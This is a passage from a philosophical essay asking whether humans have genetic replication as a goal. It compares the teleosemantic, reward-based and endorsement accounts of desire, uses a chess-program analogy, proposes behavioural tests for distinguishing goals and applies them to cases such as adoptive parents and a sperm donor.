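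He also gives the example of Cuthbert Coward, a man who wants above all to avoid injury. Selection might have given men like Cuthbert an unjustified confidence that they won't be hurt in battle, because men who fight can win things that help them reproduce. If spreading his genes were what Cuthbert wanted, he wouldn't need the false belief, because an accurate idea of what he could win would be enough to make him fight.

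Millikan distinguishes between what produces a signal and what uses it. Papineau's *Teleosemantics* illustrates this with monkeys that respond to one alarm call by running into the trees, to another by looking up, and to a third by looking down. The calls mean "leopard", "eagle" and "snake" because the listeners' responses are appropriate to those dangers. All three responses help the monkeys survive, but none of the calls means "survival". By the same reasoning, thirst is for water and a craving for sweetness is for some kind of food. Both desires help people reproduce, so reproduction can't be what distinguishes them.

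Dretske's theory relies on learning within a single life. As Papineau describes it, a desire is for the result that reinforces the behaviour the desire prompts, making the creature more likely to repeat that behaviour when the desire returns. A birth nine months later, or a grandchild decades later, comes too late to reinforce eating a particular cake.

So all three philosophers can deny that the craving is for reproduction, but they don't clearly agree on what it is for. Papineau's theory suggests sweet food, because that is what people's beliefs help them find. Millikan's suggests food that provides energy, because the rest of the body needs that energy. On Dretske's theory, the craving could be for a sweet taste or for energy, since rats learn from both.

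This uncertainty is the main difficulty for these theories. The standard example is a frog that shoots its tongue at small, dark, moving things. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether the signal in its brain means "fly", "food" or "small dark thing". According to *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, the consensus seems to be that none of the earlier proposals solves the problem convincingly. Martínez argues in *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy* that Millikan's theory has this problem too, although she denies it.

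If lightning struck a swamp and by chance assembled an exact copy of you, the copy would walk into a café and order cake. Strangely, these theories also imply that it wouldn't want the cake, because it would have no history of selection or learning.

### Goals as rewards

The philosopher Timothy Schroeder defines desire in terms of learning. In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), he argues that to want something is to have a brain that treats it as a reward. If a father wants his daughter to pass an exam, the news that she has passed sets off a learning signal in his brain that strengthens whatever habits of thought and action came before it. Schroeder thus uses reward to explain what a desire is, while Dretske uses reinforcement to explain what a desire is about.

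The best argument for this theory is that it explains why desire is connected to both action and pleasure without being the same as either. The reward system influences what people do and how they feel, but someone can want a thing they can do nothing about and aren't thinking of. The theory also fits much of the evidence about dopamine. Under it, the copy from the swamp could want cake, as long as its brain was set up to treat cake as a reward.

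On this account, most people don't want genetic replication, because their brains don't treat it as a reward. Newborn babies find sweetness rewarding, but they can't represent a gene. An adult who has learned about genes could, in principle, find it rewarding to learn that another copy of their genes exists. Genetic replication would then be as genuine a goal for that person as eating cake.

However, satisfying a desire through deliberate planning doesn't always seem to act as a reward that reinforces the means. Papineau argues against Dretske's theory by noting that he has often satisfied his desire for chocolate by going to the corner shop, but has never come to want to visit the shop for its own sake. Schroeder could reply that the learning may be too subtle to notice, such as a slightly stronger habit of turning left at the corner.

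The rats that starved while stimulating their own brains pursued the stimulation single-mindedly, but it isn't clear what they wanted if wanting something requires the brain to represent it and treat it as a reward. The current triggered the learning signal directly, whether or not the rat represented anything as good.

### Goals that people stand behind

Harry Frankfurt asked which desires are a person's own. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), he describes a drug addict who hates being addicted. The addict wants the drug, but also wants this desire not to control what he does. Frankfurt thinks the addict has rejected his desire for the drug, even though he sometimes acts on it. When he does, he may sincerely say that taking the drug isn't what he really wants.

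This is the most natural way to describe cases like the addict's, where a person's strongest desire doesn't seem to be their own. It also means that the history of a desire doesn't determine whether it is someone's own. A mother who learns why selection favoured her love for her children can endorse that love as firmly as before. And a man who learns about genes could decide that his life should be about spreading his own.

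Critics ask why a desire about desires should have more authority than any other desire. The addict might also wish he cared less about being sober, and then wonder whether to side with that wish. Frankfurt replied that a person can commit to a desire decisively enough to stop asking. But the commitment may depend on ordinary rewards. If Byrnes is right that people disown their urges largely by imagining what the people they admire would think, then endorsing a desire is another way of seeking approval.

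Endorsement also can't be necessary for having a goal, since babies want milk and can't reflect on it. It may not be sufficient either. The man who decided to live for his genes might call that his deepest goal but do nothing about it for forty years. Anyone trying to predict his behaviour would do better to ignore what he says.

### The chess-program objection

When Yudkowsky repeated Tooby and Cosmides's slogan about adaptation-executers, a reader objected that the chess computer Deep Blue tried to win *by* executing instructions. The slogan may therefore confuse two levels of description.

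This objection is partly right. Bourrat and Barron distinguish step-by-step explanations from explanations that mention goals, and the same system can have both. A full step-by-step explanation of the heart would fill a book, but it is often enough to say that the heart is for pumping blood. So although people execute adaptations, fitness could still be their goal.

But it doesn't show that fitness *is* their goal either. Suppose two chess programs both search six moves ahead. One tries to checkmate its opponent, and takes pieces because that usually helps. The other tries to take as many pieces as it can. Both execute instructions, and both take an undefended queen, although this will let the opponent checkmate them on the seventh move. If they search seven moves ahead instead, the first leaves the queen alone and the second still takes it. "It tries to win" and "it tries to take pieces"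 are at the same level of description, but each is true of only one program.

Similarly, "she wants sex" and "she wants to spread her genes" both describe what someone wants. The reader who made the objection replied that organisms maximise the fitness they *expect*, and that in unfamiliar surroundings their expectations may be wrong, as Deep Blue's sometimes were. This would explain a man who buys artificial sweeteners because he thinks they are nourishing, but not a couple who use contraception because they know it prevents pregnancy.

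"They want sex but not a baby" is a much better guide to what the couple will do next than the idea that the mistaken expectation is built into their sex drive, whatever they believe. As another reader pointed out, the second kind of explanation is compatible with anything an evolved creature does, including refusing ever to have children.

The comparison with Deep Blue also suggests a reason to distinguish a maker's goal from the goal of the thing it makes. IBM presumably wanted good publicity and built a program that played to win as a way to get it, but that doesn't mean Deep Blue was trying to get publicity. Natural selection doesn't want anything, so there is even less reason to assume that people have inherited its "goal".

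### How to tell two goals apart

Letting the chess programs see one move further separated two goals that usually lead to the same behaviour. A similar test works for people and other animals. Suppose a walker is following signposts to a mountain hut, and we want to know whether she wants to reach the hut or just enjoys following signposts. If she wants the hut, she will stop following the signposts when we tell her that somebody has turned them round. If a landslide has blocked the path, she will look for another way, even one without signposts. She will also turn down a lovely walk with plenty of signposts but no hut.

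These are tests of whether behaviour changes when the agent learns that a cue no longer leads to the outcome, whether it finds new means, and whether it accepts substitutes. Dickinson, who studied what thirsty rats will work for, uses two similar criteria. To count as pursuing a goal, an animal has to stop working for an outcome it no longer values and notice when a different action starts to produce the outcome. Dickinson argues that rats meet both. Okasha considers the second criterion too strict, since an animal might act on something like beliefs and desires without being able to learn what causes what. So an animal that fails to find new means may still have the goal.

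The test with substitutes works even on very simple animals. Some freshwater plankton move up and down as the daylight changes. The philosopher Larry Wright argued that their goal is to keep the light around them roughly constant, because experiments with artificial lights can show that they respond to the light itself. The benefit is something else that normally goes with light. Wright thought it was a steady supply of oxygen, while Okasha thinks it is more likely to be safety from predators.

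An animal can pass a single test for a genuine goal by following a simple rule. *Portia* spiders take long detours to reach their prey, even when this means losing sight of it, and appear to study the ground before they set off. Experiments showed that the spider follows a simple rule about which way to turn, based on the horizontal lines it can see, even though it looks as if it is finding new means to a goal. Experimenters therefore have to vary the obstacle in ways that a simple rule couldn't handle.

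People are harder to test because they want many things at once. Someone who keeps smoking after learning about lung cancer may still want a long life. The tests show which goal is stronger in a particular choice, so they are good at ruling out an overriding goal. They can easily miss a weak one, which affects the choice only when the options are otherwise equal.

### Four cases

The table shows what each account implies about four examples, and what the tests suggest.

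| Case | Prediction (Dennett) | Content (Millikan, Papineau, Dretske) | Reward (Schroeder) | Endorsement (Frankfurt) | The three tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sweet tooth | Eating sweet things | Sweet food or energy, depending on the theory | A sweet taste, perhaps energy too | Not one's own goal if one would rather be rid of it | Sweetness. People find new sources of it, and accept sweeteners that they know have almost no energy |
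| Love for an adopted child | The child's welfare | The child's welfare, if learning can give a desire its purpose | The child's welfare | The child's welfare | This child's welfare. The parents know there is no genetic link, look for new ways to help, and would presumably refuse to swap the child for a genetic one |
| A couple using contraception | Sex without pregnancy | Sex, for the desire that selection shaped | Sex and closeness | Sex, and the number of children they have decided on | Sex. They know it won't lead to a baby, and took steps to make sure of that |
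| A donor who wants hundreds of offspring | Many offspring | Many offspring, if he can form the idea | Offspring, attention or being needed, whichever his brain treats as a reward | Many offspring, if he stands behind the wish | Unknown |

The accounts mostly agree about the couple, who may still want two children and stop the contraception next year.

Adoptive parents' love is harder for the content theories to explain. Selection presumably favoured parental love because it helped people raise children who carried their genes. If that history alone decides what the love is about, an adoptive mother's love is a kind of mistake, like a frog's attempt to eat a pellet that looks like a fly. Few adoptive parents would accept this description, and the tests count against it, because a mother who knows all the facts has no mistake to correct. Papineau can avoid the problem because he thinks learning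 during a person's lifetime can also give a desire its purpose. The mother's wish for this particular child to be well could have developed as she cared for them.

The donor is the only one of the four who might want genetic replication as such. Selection can't have shaped a desire for hundreds of children by artificial insemination. But Papineau thinks people build beliefs from concepts they can combine in new ways. If desires work similarly, a man who has the concepts of a gene and a copy can want more copies of his genes.

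The tests could show whether he does. Suppose the clinic tells him it mixed up the samples and half of "his" children are another man's. He has lost very little if he mainly wanted to help infertile couples, but if he wanted offspring, he will want to make up the number. Next, suppose he can pay either to have one more child of his own or for fertility treatment that will give his brother three. By Hamilton's rule, his brother's three children count for more than one of his own, so a man who wanted copies of his genes should pay for the treatment. Finally, suppose he is offered worldwide fame as the father of a thousand children who aren't really his. If he made up the missing number, helped his brother and turned down the fame, and still endorsed the wish after thinking it over, it would be hard to deny on any of the four accounts that his brain cared about genetic replication.
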